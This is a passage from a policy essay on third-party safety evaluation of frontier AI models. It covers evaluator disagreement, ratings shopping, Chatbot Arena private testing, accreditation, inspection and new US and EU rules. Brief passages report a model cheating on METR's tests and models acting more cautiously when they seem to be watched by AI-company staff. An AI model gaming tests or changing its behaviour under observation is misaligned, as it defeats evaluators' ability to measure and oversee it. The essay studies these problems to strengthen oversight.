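Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers has to decide how to test a model, and there is no settled method. The Center for Democracy and Technology calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and sees little agreement about the key risks or how they might arise. This supports the fourth premise of the leniency argument, that readers cannot easily tell a mild report from an accurate one. Without an agreed method, readers have no standard to check a report against, and honest evaluators will often disagree, so a lenient evaluator is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

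### Why honest evaluators disagree

Suppose Birch and Cedar both test Alder's new model for its ability to break into computer systems. Both are competent, and neither cares whether Alder is pleased.

A model may fail a task because it can't do it or because the tester asked badly. Birch spends three weeks rewording its instructions and training the model a little further on similar problems, while Cedar stops after three days. Both evaluators report truthfully what they saw, but the model looks more dangerous in Birch's report, and there is no rule for when an evaluator has tried hard enough.

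The tools an evaluator gives the model also matter. Birch lets it run commands, search the internet and check its own work, while Cedar only chats with it. Developers change the tools and the number of tasks even when they test their own models on the same public benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks. Anthropic ran 489 of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with three tools, then all 500 for Claude 4 with two tools. OpenAI long used a subset of 477. People quote these scores side by side despite the differences, and SWE-bench Verified is far simpler than a test for dangerous abilities.

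Birch and Cedar may also have different attackers in mind. Birch asks whether the model gives a novice criminal skills he lacks, while Cedar asks whether it saves time for a government hacking team that already has those skills. They could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same transcript.

Evaluators may then set different thresholds for danger, as when Birch thought one successful attack was enough and Cedar wanted to know how many hours it took. Even if they agree on a threshold, chance can change the result. Birch got past the safeguards in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%. If 30% is the true rate, another 40 attempts would usually produce between 7 and 17 successes. If both evaluators call safeguards weak when at least a quarter of attacks succeed, a repeat of Birch's test would fall below that threshold about one time in five.

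Finally, the model may behave differently for different testers. The non-profit Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason longer and more critically, when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. A model that takes Birch's testers for such employees might therefore behave more safely with them than with a criminal. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does, which makes the effect harder to detect. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants evaluators to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples would reveal new problems before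 they cause harm.

Assessments can also differ in a more basic way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes confirmation from robustness assessments. In confirmation, an outsider checks how a developer ran its own tests and whether they support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods. A law that asked only for a "third-party assessment" could accept either.

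### One model, two scores

An experiment in March 2025 showed how far results can differ for the same model. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena without telling the organisers. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model and publish a ranking that the industry watches closely.

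Two copies of the same model scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer free to choose which score to publish would have gained 17 points and four places from that noise, even though its model was no better.

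Evaluators can be expected to disagree more than this example shows, because both copies went through the same procedure. OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath were much further apart, but their test conditions also differed. Neither case involves two outside evaluators judging the same danger, and that judgment would leave more room for disagreement than counting votes or correct answers.

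### Shopping without a dishonest evaluator

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, explain how such disagreement can mislead the public even when everyone who writes a report is honest. In their model, each rating agency forms an unbiased estimate of an investment's value. The issuer can collect several estimates and disclose only the most favorable. Investors take the disclosed rating at face value, without allowing for the ones withheld.

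If the investment is simple, the estimates are nearly identical, so there is little point in paying for more than one. If it is complex, the estimates vary more, and the most favorable may be well above the truth. Published ratings are then too generous on average, even though no agency has inflated its estimate. More agencies make the problem worse because the issuer has more estimates to choose from.

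Suppose evaluators score a model's danger from 0 to 100. If their scores typically scatter by 2 points around the true value, the lowest of five scores will on average be about 2 points too low. If they scatter by 20 points, it will be about 23 points too low. Scores for frontier models are probably closer to the second case.

Suppose a model's true danger is one standard deviation above the danger line, where the standard deviation measures how widely evaluators' readings typically scatter. An honest evaluator will read the model as safe only if it underestimates the danger by more than one standard deviation. If errors follow a bell curve, this happens 16% of the time, so the evaluator is right 84% of the time.

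If Alder hires three such evaluators, the chance that all three are right is 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.84, or about 60%. In the remaining 40% of cases, at least one evaluator honestly reports that Alder's dangerous model is safe. With five evaluators, the chance of at least one such report rises to 58%.

These figures assume that the evaluators' errors are independent. But evaluators share test questions, software and training, and a model that hides an ability from one may hide it from all. Shared errors lower the figures, as the table shows for a case in which half the variance in errors comes from a source common to all evaluators.

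| Honest evaluators hired | Chance that at least one reads the model as safe, independent errors | The same chance, half the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% |

If evaluators shared all their errors, hiring more of them would not help Alder, and the chance would stay at 16%. The drawback is that when a shared method misses something, all five reports miss it, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

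Shopping also works best for models close to the line. If the model is two standard deviations above it, the chance of getting at least one mild report from five independent evaluators falls to 11%. A developer also can't collect opinions on a frontier model as easily as an issuer can collect ratings. It would have to give each evaluator weeks of access, any of them might leak the result, and there are perhaps a dozen to choose from. Shopping would become more likely if a law required one acceptable report and many accredited evaluators could supply it.

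### Private tests on a public leaderboard

AI developers have privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the best result. They could see each version's score and withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. Singh and colleagues combined data on two million votes with records of which anonymous models appeared on the site. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

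The gain from this practice comes partly from luck, as with the identical copies, and partly from picking a version that voters prefer. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different near-final versions of a larger model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. A developer that publishes only the higher-scoring version benefits from Arena voters' preference for it, and probably also from luckier votes.

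The size of the effect of luck is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one part of their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from 20 versions, so neither figure deserves much weight. LMArena, the organisers' company, replied that the simulation arbitrarily set how much the versions varied. By its own analysis, a developer that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain would disappear as new votes came in.

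LMArena also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made it clear. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena had a reputation to protect. By late May 2025, LMArena had run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and evaluated just over 400 public models.

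Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, but Arena did not adopt that rule. Its policy as of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several anonymous versions and receive the results privately. But if a developer releases a version tested this way, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough people have voted on the public model. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to do this only for developers that tested more than ten versions in parallel. Developers that list a model shortly before its release must also confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.

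Fresh votes should remove most of the luck, since a version that scored well by chance will then score lower. But they come only after the launch, when many people have already seen the preliminary score. The public also learns nothing from them about the versions the developer discarded or how many there were.

Arena now sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, including some that it ranks. Its annualised revenue reached $100 million eight months after it began selling them, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). When it announced the service, LMArena promised to evaluate all models by the same method and give none preferential treatment. The dispute over private testing began before Arena sold evaluations, and nothing in it shows that payment has changed a score.

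### How disagreement hides a softened finding

Shopping needs no dishonesty, but the same spread of honest results makes it hard to detect an evaluator that does soften its findings. If Birch quietly shifted every reading half a standard deviation in the client's favour, it would read the model in the example as safe 31% of the time instead of 16%. Over ten such models, it would write about three mild reports, where an honest evaluator would write one or two. Nobody could infer catering from that difference, and outsiders wouldn't know how dangerous the ten models were. METR, which has the longest public record, lists only fifteen evaluations in three and a half years.

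In the inequality d × V > q × L, unsettled methods lower q, the chance of exposure. They may also lower L, because Birch can defend a questioned report by saying that it used less effort or assumed a different attacker. Some respectable colleague will probably agree that the choice was reasonable, and Birch will then keep its other clients.

Unsettled methods make it even easier to justify a narrow scope. When Birch tested Alder's safeguards only in English, knowing they failed in Welsh, it could defend this by pointing out that no standard lists the languages an evaluator must try. Desai warns that customers may mistake the findings of a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement of the system. She also raises the case of a developer that pushes to narrow a finding about a serious vulnerability. If the evaluator agreed, the developer could play down the problem without disputing the evidence.

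A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI tools that employers use in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes these audits as apparently scoped too narrowly to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. The narrow scope came from the law rather than from auditors competing for clients, so the case isn't evidence that auditors compete by being lenient. It does suggest that audits can achieve little even when everyone complies with the requirement.

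### Why "best practice" is hard to enforce

In fast-moving fields, lawmakers often require people to follow best practice instead of writing a detailed method into the law. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they have incorporated national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", according to the California governor's office (2025). If the industry has no consensus on a question, a developer can satisfy that part of the requirement by describing whatever it already does.

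The same problem affects rules for evaluators. California's SB 813 concerns standards for AI auditors and the designation of some of them as independent verification organizations. A June version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), would have tested whether an AI system reflected "emerging best practices" and kept its risk at an "appropriate" level. If the state accused Birch of ignoring best practice by testing for only three days, Birch would ask where a longer test is required, and could call Cedar's staff to testify that they do the same. The state would probably lose if it brought the case, but more likely it never would.

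Other parts of that version would be easier to enforce. It listed material misrepresentation in a report as a ground for suspending an auditor's registration. Whether Birch made the 40 attempts it reported or only 15 is a question of fact, which can be settled without agreeing on test methods. The weakness is therefore mainly in judgements about how much testing is enough, which are the ones a lenient evaluator would want to adjust. The law California enacted leaves the standards to working groups convened by a state agency, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, so an auditor could not yet break them.

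### Why unsettled methods may also restrain leniency

Unsettled test methods help keep evaluators honest in some ways, because an evaluator has less to sell when there is no agreed pass mark. Alder would be paying for a long report whose qualifications a journalist might quote. That could change if the law required a verdict or regulators treated the existence of a report as one.

A report that gives its reasons is also easier to criticize. METR could show what was wrong with Anthropic's argument in May because the company had explained it, including the staff survey. A bare "low risk" would have been much harder to contest. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, the assumptions that shaped their work and the version of the system they examined. If Birch had to do this, readers would at least learn that the testers used only English,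 although they might not learn that Alder knew about Welsh.

Repeatable tests can also expose an outlying result. Singh and colleagues could study private testing on Arena because Arena applies one method to many models, and because its published data and the data they collected themselves gave them enough votes to analyse. Epoch could check OpenAI's claim about o3 by running the public model on Epoch's own problems. If three evaluators ran the same test on the same model and Cedar's result was far milder than the others, Cedar would have to explain the difference.

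Publishing a test so that others can repeat it works less well for the dangers that worry people most. Evaluators can't publish a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons without telling people what to ask, and few outsiders get the access they would need to repeat a test on an unreleased model. A settled method makes a lenient result detectable in principle, but the chance of exposure rises only if another evaluator or an inspector runs the test again. New York's vehicle emissions test was computerised and the same everywhere, yet garages with more rivals still passed more cars.

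### Publishing every assessment

The most direct answer to shopping is to require a developer to publish every assessment it commissions. In the earlier example, five honest evaluators with independent errors gave Alder a 58% chance of at least one mild report. If readers saw all five and averaged them, the chance of the average coming out on the safe side would be about 1%, or about 10% if half the variance in errors is shared. Published together, the reports Alder could have used to mislead the public would inform it better than any single report could. Bolton and colleagues' rule that every issuer must buy both ratings also works because it leaves the issuer nothing to choose.

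The improvement depends on readers using all the evidence. A critic who relies only on the harshest report makes the opposite mistake. For a model one standard deviation on the safe side of the line, there is also a 58% chance that at least one of five independent evaluators will call it dangerous. A developer that expected headlines about the worst of five reports might commission only one. It could then no longer shop for a lenient result, but the public would have one opinion instead of five.

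There is also a serious argument for keeping early test results private for a time. Developers learn from early tests, as Anthropic did when Apollo Research warned against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4. If every poor result on an unfinished model became public at once, developers might give outside evaluators access later or not at all. Publishing the early findings alongside the results for the released model, as Anthropic did, preserves most of the benefit. Singh and colleagues propose something similar for Arena, which would limit how many private versions a developer can test, perhaps to three at a time, and disclose all scores.

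Somebody also has to know that an assessment took place. The developer could list each one in a public register when it signs the contract, before it knows the result, and later explain any that were never published. Evaluators could also announce their own contracts if confidentiality clauses allowed it. A determined developer might avoid the register by asking for informal advice instead of a report, or by asking several evaluators how they would test the model and hiring the one with the most lenient plan. In the second case, Alder would have shopped for a lenient evaluator even though it commissioned only one assessment and published it.

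### Fixing the method before the results

An evaluator can also write down its method before it sees any results, specifying the attacker it assumes, the tools and time it will use, the questions it will leave out, and the result that would count as dangerous. Suppose Birch had published a rule that it would call safeguards weak when at least a quarter of attacks succeeded. Once 12 of 40 attempts had succeeded, its managers could not have changed "weak" to "adequate" without breaking that rule. A reader could see that the rule had been broken without expertise in computer attacks.

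Arena already applies a simple version of the idea to public models. Once testing begins, neither Arena nor the developer can pause or stop it, and Arena publishes the score at the end. Arena can withhold results only for unreleased models, and the complaints about selective publication were about those models.

Test methods for frontier models are still developing, so a rigid test plan would do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated so often that METR's planned measurement was unreliable, and publishing only that number would have misled readers. The plan therefore has to allow changes, with a dated explanation of each one. A lenient evaluator could abuse that freedom, but readers would see the changes, and a record of changes that always favoured the client would be a kind of evidence of leniency that nobody has now.

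Developers could also train a model to do well on a method they know in advance. Singh and colleagues found that a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions resembling those on Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as they increased the share of Arena data in its training from none to 70%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about the live leaderboard. But an evaluator that published its whole test beforehand would also be using a fixed set of questions. It should publish the procedure and the danger line but keep the questions secret until the test is over.

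An evaluator could still write a lenient plan. Cedar could commit to testing for only three days and only in English, follow the plan exactly and publish everything. Evaluators would then compete by offering lenient plans instead of lenient findings, and Alder could compare those plans before hiring anyone. The advantage is that everyone else could compare them too. A regulator who thought three days was too short could object before testing began, when Cedar had no result to defend and Alder had no release waiting on it.

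## What accreditation and inspection could change

A regulator can reject Cedar's three-day plan only if the law gives it some power over evaluators. That power usually comes from accreditation, because a body that accredits evaluators can set conditions and withdraw the accreditation. But accreditation also changes the market in some ways that make leniency more profitable.

### What an accreditor checks

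Accreditors judge an evaluator as an organisation. Their assessors visit, read some files, perhaps watch a team at work, and return every year or two.

Accreditors visiting Birch would find that it employs people who can attack computer systems, keeps records of its tests and has a policy on shareholdings. Its file on Alder would contain a report signed by the right people. The accreditors would not attack Alder's model themselves, and they would probably not ask whether 12 successes in 40 attempts make safeguards "weak" or "adequate", because that is the professional judgement they have accredited Birch to make.

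California's criteria for designating IVOs concern the evaluator and do not require the state to check whether a particular report was right. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable methods, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed party's control. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods.

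Such checks are still worth having, because they can keep out incompetent evaluators and those that a developer secretly owns. They can also limit price cutting if they require a minimum number of qualified staff. Catering is much harder to prevent this way, since even a competent and well-run evaluator can soften the wording of its findings.

### How a badge changes the temptation

In the inequality d × V > q × L, the threat of losing accreditation raises L, the loss that follows exposure, and inspection raises q, the chance of exposure. But when evaluators hold the same accreditation, clients can more easily replace one with another, which raises d, how much leniency increases the chance of keeping a client. Clients who need only an accredited evaluator may also stay after a scandal, which lowers L.

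Suppose that without accreditation, Alder would have to explain to journalists and customers why it had dropped Birch for Cedar, an unknown rival. A harsh report might then lower Birch's chance of keeping Alder only from 90% to 80%. If Birch and Cedar are both accredited, Alder doesn't have to explain the switch, and a harsh report lowers the chance to 60%. The table shows how these changes affect Birch. The figures are invented, and each client is again worth $4 million.

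| Situation | d | L | Softening pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accreditation, and Alder would have to explain a switch | 0.1 | $16 million | 2.5% |
| Accreditation, and the other four clients leave after a scandal | 0.3 | $16 million | 7.5% |
| Accreditation, and two of the four stay because the badge still counts | 0.3 | $8 million | 15% |
| Accreditation, and the accreditor is certain to strike Birch off | 0.3 | nearly $20 million | about 6% |

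In this example, Birch is more tempted than it was without accreditation, even if the accreditor never hesitates to remove an offender. A smaller rise in d would reverse that result, and nobody knows how large the rise would be for frontier AI. But the example shows why the threat of removal may not be enough.

Accreditors also hesitate to withdraw accreditation. If Birch had only an even chance of losing its accreditation, the threshold would be almost 9%. With perhaps a dozen evaluators in the field, striking one off could leave developers unable to get the assessments they need. There is a precedent in accounting. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, four large firms audited nearly all big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors made a deal with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they were afraid of losing another firm.

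Inspection can make up the difference. Suppose an inspector repeats one in five of Birch's assessments and recognises a softened finding half the time. Inspection alone then has a 10% chance of exposing Birch, which combines with the 5% chance it already faced to give 14.5%. At that level, softening no longer pays if the accreditor is at all likely to remove Birch's accreditation. If Birch would keep its accreditation and half its other clients, softening still just pays, because the chance of exposure would have to reach 15% to deter it. Inspection and removal therefore work much better together than either does alone.

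Inspectors would not always need to repeat the tests, because they could read the evaluator's records. When Birch's managers changed "weak" to "adequate", they left behind an earlier draft and some e-mails, and several testers were annoyed. Reading the drafts would cost less than attacking the model again and, unlike a repeat test, would show that Birch had first reached a harsher view. It would also distinguish catering from honest disagreement, which is difficult to do from outside while test methods remain unsettled. Managers who expected inspectors to read their records might give their opinions by telephone, so inspectors would also have to interview the testers.

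### When the law gives the badge its value

Regulation can make a certifier's findings less reliable even if the certifier has no rivals and nobody trusts it too much. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows this in a model of a single rating agency and investors who understand exactly what it is doing. Investors use the agency's ratings to identify good projects, but high ratings also bring a regulatory advantage, because rules let banks and insurers hold highly rated investments on easier terms.

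In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all projects are good and gain $10 million if investors finance them, while the other half lose $4 million. If the rating agency gives every project a high rating, investors finance them all and the average gain is $3 million. If it spends $1 million investigating each project and gives high ratings only to the good ones, the average gain is $5 million minus the $1 million cost, or $4 million. The agency can charge more when its ratings create more value, so it investigates.

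Now suppose that regulation makes every high rating worth an extra $3 million to whoever holds the investment. Rating everything highly is then worth $6 million per project, while investigating is worth only $5.5 million because only half the projects get the bonus. The agency stops investigating and sells a high rating for every project. Investors know the ratings contain no information but pay anyway to get the regulatory advantage.

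In this example, the agency gives up investigating once the bonus exceeds $2 million. If investigating cost $1.5 million per project instead, it would give up at $1 million. Opp and colleagues draw the same conclusion about complex investments, which cost more to assess. They also find that a regulatory advantage too small to make the agency give up can make ratings more or less informative, though it always increases the number of high ratings. The legal use of ratings therefore threatens their accuracy mainly when the advantage is large and investigating is expensive.

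Finding out whether a frontier model is dangerous is expensive. How much an evaluator gains by being lenient depends on what the law gives a developer in return for a good report, and California's legislators changed their minds about what that should be. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the successive versions of the bill. An early version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could prove otherwise. Such a certificate would be worth a great deal to a developer, even if the certifier had not examined the model carefully.

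The enacted version gives much less. A court may treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant to a lawsuit but not as conclusive, and nobody has to hire an IVO to release a model. This removes most of what could make a certificate from a lax audit valuable. It also weakens the threat of losing designation, because an IVO could keep working without it for any client that still wanted its services.

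The model leaves out harm to third parties. Its investors bear the losses from bad projects and account for them in the price they pay, but the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no part in the sale of the certificate. A developer and its evaluator could both gain from an uninformative report while others carried the risk, so the regulatory advantage needed to corrupt evaluations may be smaller than it is for bonds.

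### European certifiers of medical devices

Europe's system for approving medical devices is probably the closest precedent for a market of officially designated evaluators. To sell a hip or breast implant in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a national government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier, which can be in any member country, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. In 2012 there were around eighty notified bodies, and a lax one in one country could sell the same permission as a strict one in another.

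That year reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the system by posing as a Chinese company seeking approval for a hip implant that did not exist. Its file described an all-metal design resembling implants that had harmed patients by shedding metal into their bodies. A Czech certifier that reviewed the file was prepared to approve the implant, and a representative of another certifier told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

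The reporters' sting is good evidence that designation had not removed the weakest certifiers from the market. The reporters were looking for weak certifiers, so their success is little evidence of how the typical one behaves, but a manufacturer with a bad product also looks for weak certifiers and needs only one. The sting is weaker evidence of leniency competition, because the reporters could not show that strict certifiers had relaxed their standards to keep up.

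The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, a large company with a good reputation, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's products before French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010. According to a 2017 judgment of the European Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined the company's business records or had any implants inspected.

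The court held that certifiers had no general duty to do those things, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. TÜV said that PIP had deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. The case is mainly about a lying manufacturer, but it is relevant to accreditation because an accreditor checking TÜV's procedures during those years might have found little wrong, even though a single test of an implant would have exposed the fraud.

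From 2013, the EU tightened its supervision of the certifiers. It sent joint teams, including experts from other countries and the European Commission, to do checks previously left to the government that had designated each certifier. Certifiers also had to start visiting manufacturers without warning. Within a few years the number of certifiers fell from around eighty to fewer than sixty. Some had failed the new checks or given up part of their work, and others presumably left because compliance cost too much.

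The fall suggests that national governments had been designating certifiers that their neighbours would not have accepted. It doesn't show that the remaining certifiers became stricter in their findings, because the joint teams assessed certifiers and did not re-examine every certificate. Manufacturers also had fewer certifiers to choose from, which should have lowered d. But having fewer certifiers also caused delays. A new regulation required every certifier to apply for designation again, and only about twenty had succeeded by the time it took effect in 2021. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for devices already on the market, partly to prevent shortages.

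There are perhaps a dozen evaluators of frontier AI, so a similar reduction could leave a developer with only two or three to choose from. Evaluators would then compete less by being lenient, but each would be harder to remove, and the accreditor would be under pressure to accept weak applicants.

### What the new rules provide

The American and European rules for AI evaluators mostly let developers choose their own evaluators. They differ more in how they define independence and in what can happen to an evaluator that does poor work.

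| Scheme | Who chooses the evaluator | Independence | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which must retain an auditor | The auditor must be an independent third party | The attorney general enforces the act, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment, if anyone does | Market-rate fees allowed, but none that depend on results | Yearly report by the IVO; the state can suspend or end its designation |
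| California AB 1405 | Whoever buys the audit | No seeking a job with the client during the audit; no interest likely to impair objectivity | The state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from its registry |
| White House accord | The developer | The accord uses the word without defining it | None |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Evaluators must be independent and qualified | No accreditation of evaluators |

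Illinois created the first American requirement for independent audits of frontier developers. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026 according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audit requirement begins a year later.

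The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This is narrower than judging whether a model is dangerous, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The maximum fine of $3 million is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue above which the law requires an audit, so a fine alone gives developers little reason to prefer a strict auditor. The act may do more through disclosure. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it contains rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An inspector could one day read the records that are kept.

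California has two laws, both signed on 9 September 2026, and the one with the heavier penalty for auditors has the weaker check on them. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a registry of AI auditors that the state must open by 1 January 2029. After that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering, so removal from the registry would end an auditor's business in the state. But an auditor can apparently register by supplying information and paying a fee, without passing a test of skill.

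SB 813 does test IVOs for expertise, using criteria that the Government Operations Agency must publish by 1 January 2028. Designation is voluntary, though, so an evaluator that loses it can still work. A single scheme that combined SB 813's expertise test with the other law's compulsory membership would give the state much more control over evaluators.

An earlier version of SB 813 was more ambitious. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would have included the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board. The commission would have written a minimum standard and a stricter one, and IVOs would have been "super-auditors" able to judge models against the stricter one. Legislators removed the commission in August and gave its work to the existing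 agency. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies that evaluators judge will help write the criteria for evaluators.

Several provisions of SB 813 could still raise q. The agency must plan for removing an IVO that misrepresents something in an audit report, lets a conflict of interest impair its independence or fails to keep adequate documents. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods and on any change in its funding that bears on its independence. If it redacts the report, it must explain why and keep the original for five years. But the law doesn't require the state to repeat any assessment or read a sample of an IVO's files. AB 1405 lets members of the public report misconduct and forbids auditors to retaliate against whistleblowers. The ban on retaliation may be the most useful rule in either law,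 because Birch's employees are the people who know that its report once read "weak".

Another provision of SB 813 may widen developers' choice of auditors. Where practicable, the agency must accept an audit prepared to satisfy substantially similar requirements elsewhere. That saves a developer from paying twice for the same work. But if another state had similar requirements on paper and lax supervision, a developer could go there for a more lenient auditor, as manufacturers could in Europe.

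A federal system could prevent that. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, provides for licensed IVOs and twice-yearly reviews. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that the draft appeared in June 2026, the same week that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal regulation. A national licence would raise L more than California's designation does, because an evaluator that lost it could not keep working under another state's designation. Two reviews a year would give evaluators more repeat business, so each developer's goodwill would also be worth more to them.

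The White House accord of 29 September 2026 will be the first scheme to operate. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members that receives the reports. The committee could in principle help, because directors who fear being blamed for an accident may want a frank evaluator and could protect it from managers who don't. But the directors, like the managers, work for the developer's shareholders.

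The timetable suggests that companies will settle the details themselves. They have promised to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but Stan reports that they need minimum internal standards for their safety controls only by 31 January 2027. Each company will therefore pick its auditor before the standards for judging its controls have to exist. OpenAI presents its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

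The accord leaves room for later regulation. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote its statement that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". They also report that President Trump planned to name about ten people to watch over the enterprise. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself.

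In the EU, a developer can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one that has already proved acceptable, or the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception is reasonable when qualified evaluators are scarce, but it also gives developers some reason to reject evaluators as unqualified. An official list of accredited evaluators would make such rejections harder to justify.

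By the time California publishes its criteria, the six developers should have worked with their chosen auditors for a year, and Illinois's annual audits will be starting. SB 813 requires the agency to consider standards already published by AI auditors and AI companies. The early auditors' norms, including how long they test and what they leave out, could therefore become the official benchmark for later audits.

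### An auditor of auditors

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and his colleagues propose would fill the largest gap in these rules, the lack of routine checks on finished work. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed with accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The board inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The board publishes the serious shortcomings they find and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies.

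In 46% of the audits that the board reviewed in 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so this is not the rate for all audits. Still, these auditors were accredited and knew they might be inspected, which suggests that inspection reduces poor work without eliminating it.

Better evidence comes from foreign auditors. Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board, wherever it is based, but for years some countries refused to let the board's inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared registered firms that inspectors could reach with those they could not. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and more likely to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Countries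 that admitted the inspectors may have differed from the others in ways that the study's adjustments missed. But the result fits the prediction that a higher q makes certifiers stricter, and registration alone cannot explain it because both groups were registered.

A board for AI evaluators would have far less to inspect than the PCAOB does. If six developers were each assessed twice a year, there would be twelve reports, and an inspector could read the files behind every one. Repeating the tests would be harder, because developers would have to give another group of outsiders the same access the evaluator had, and somebody would have to preserve the version of the model that the evaluator tested.

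The inspector would also need to hire experts from the small pool that developers and evaluators already share, and both their pay and its overall budget would be a problem. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. That registry would mostly collect information and handle complaints, so a board able to repeat a METR-style assessment lasting several weeks would presumably cost more.

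Even a well-funded inspector would struggle with scope narrowing. If Birch agreed with Alder to test only in English and did so, its files would be in order. The inspector could object only if a rule required other languages, or if it had the power to call a scope unreasonable without such a rule. Publishing inspection results would help, because even if the inspector couldn't punish Birch for its narrow test, it could report publicly that three of Birch's rivals had tested in twelve languages.

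The accreditor or inspector must itself be reliable. If evaluators could choose among several accreditors, the accreditors would have the same incentive to be lenient, since asking fewer questions could win them evaluators. European countries avoid this in ordinary accreditation by each having a single national body. But a single body can still be slow, or come under the influence of the industry or the government of the day.

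### Objections, and who might be shut out

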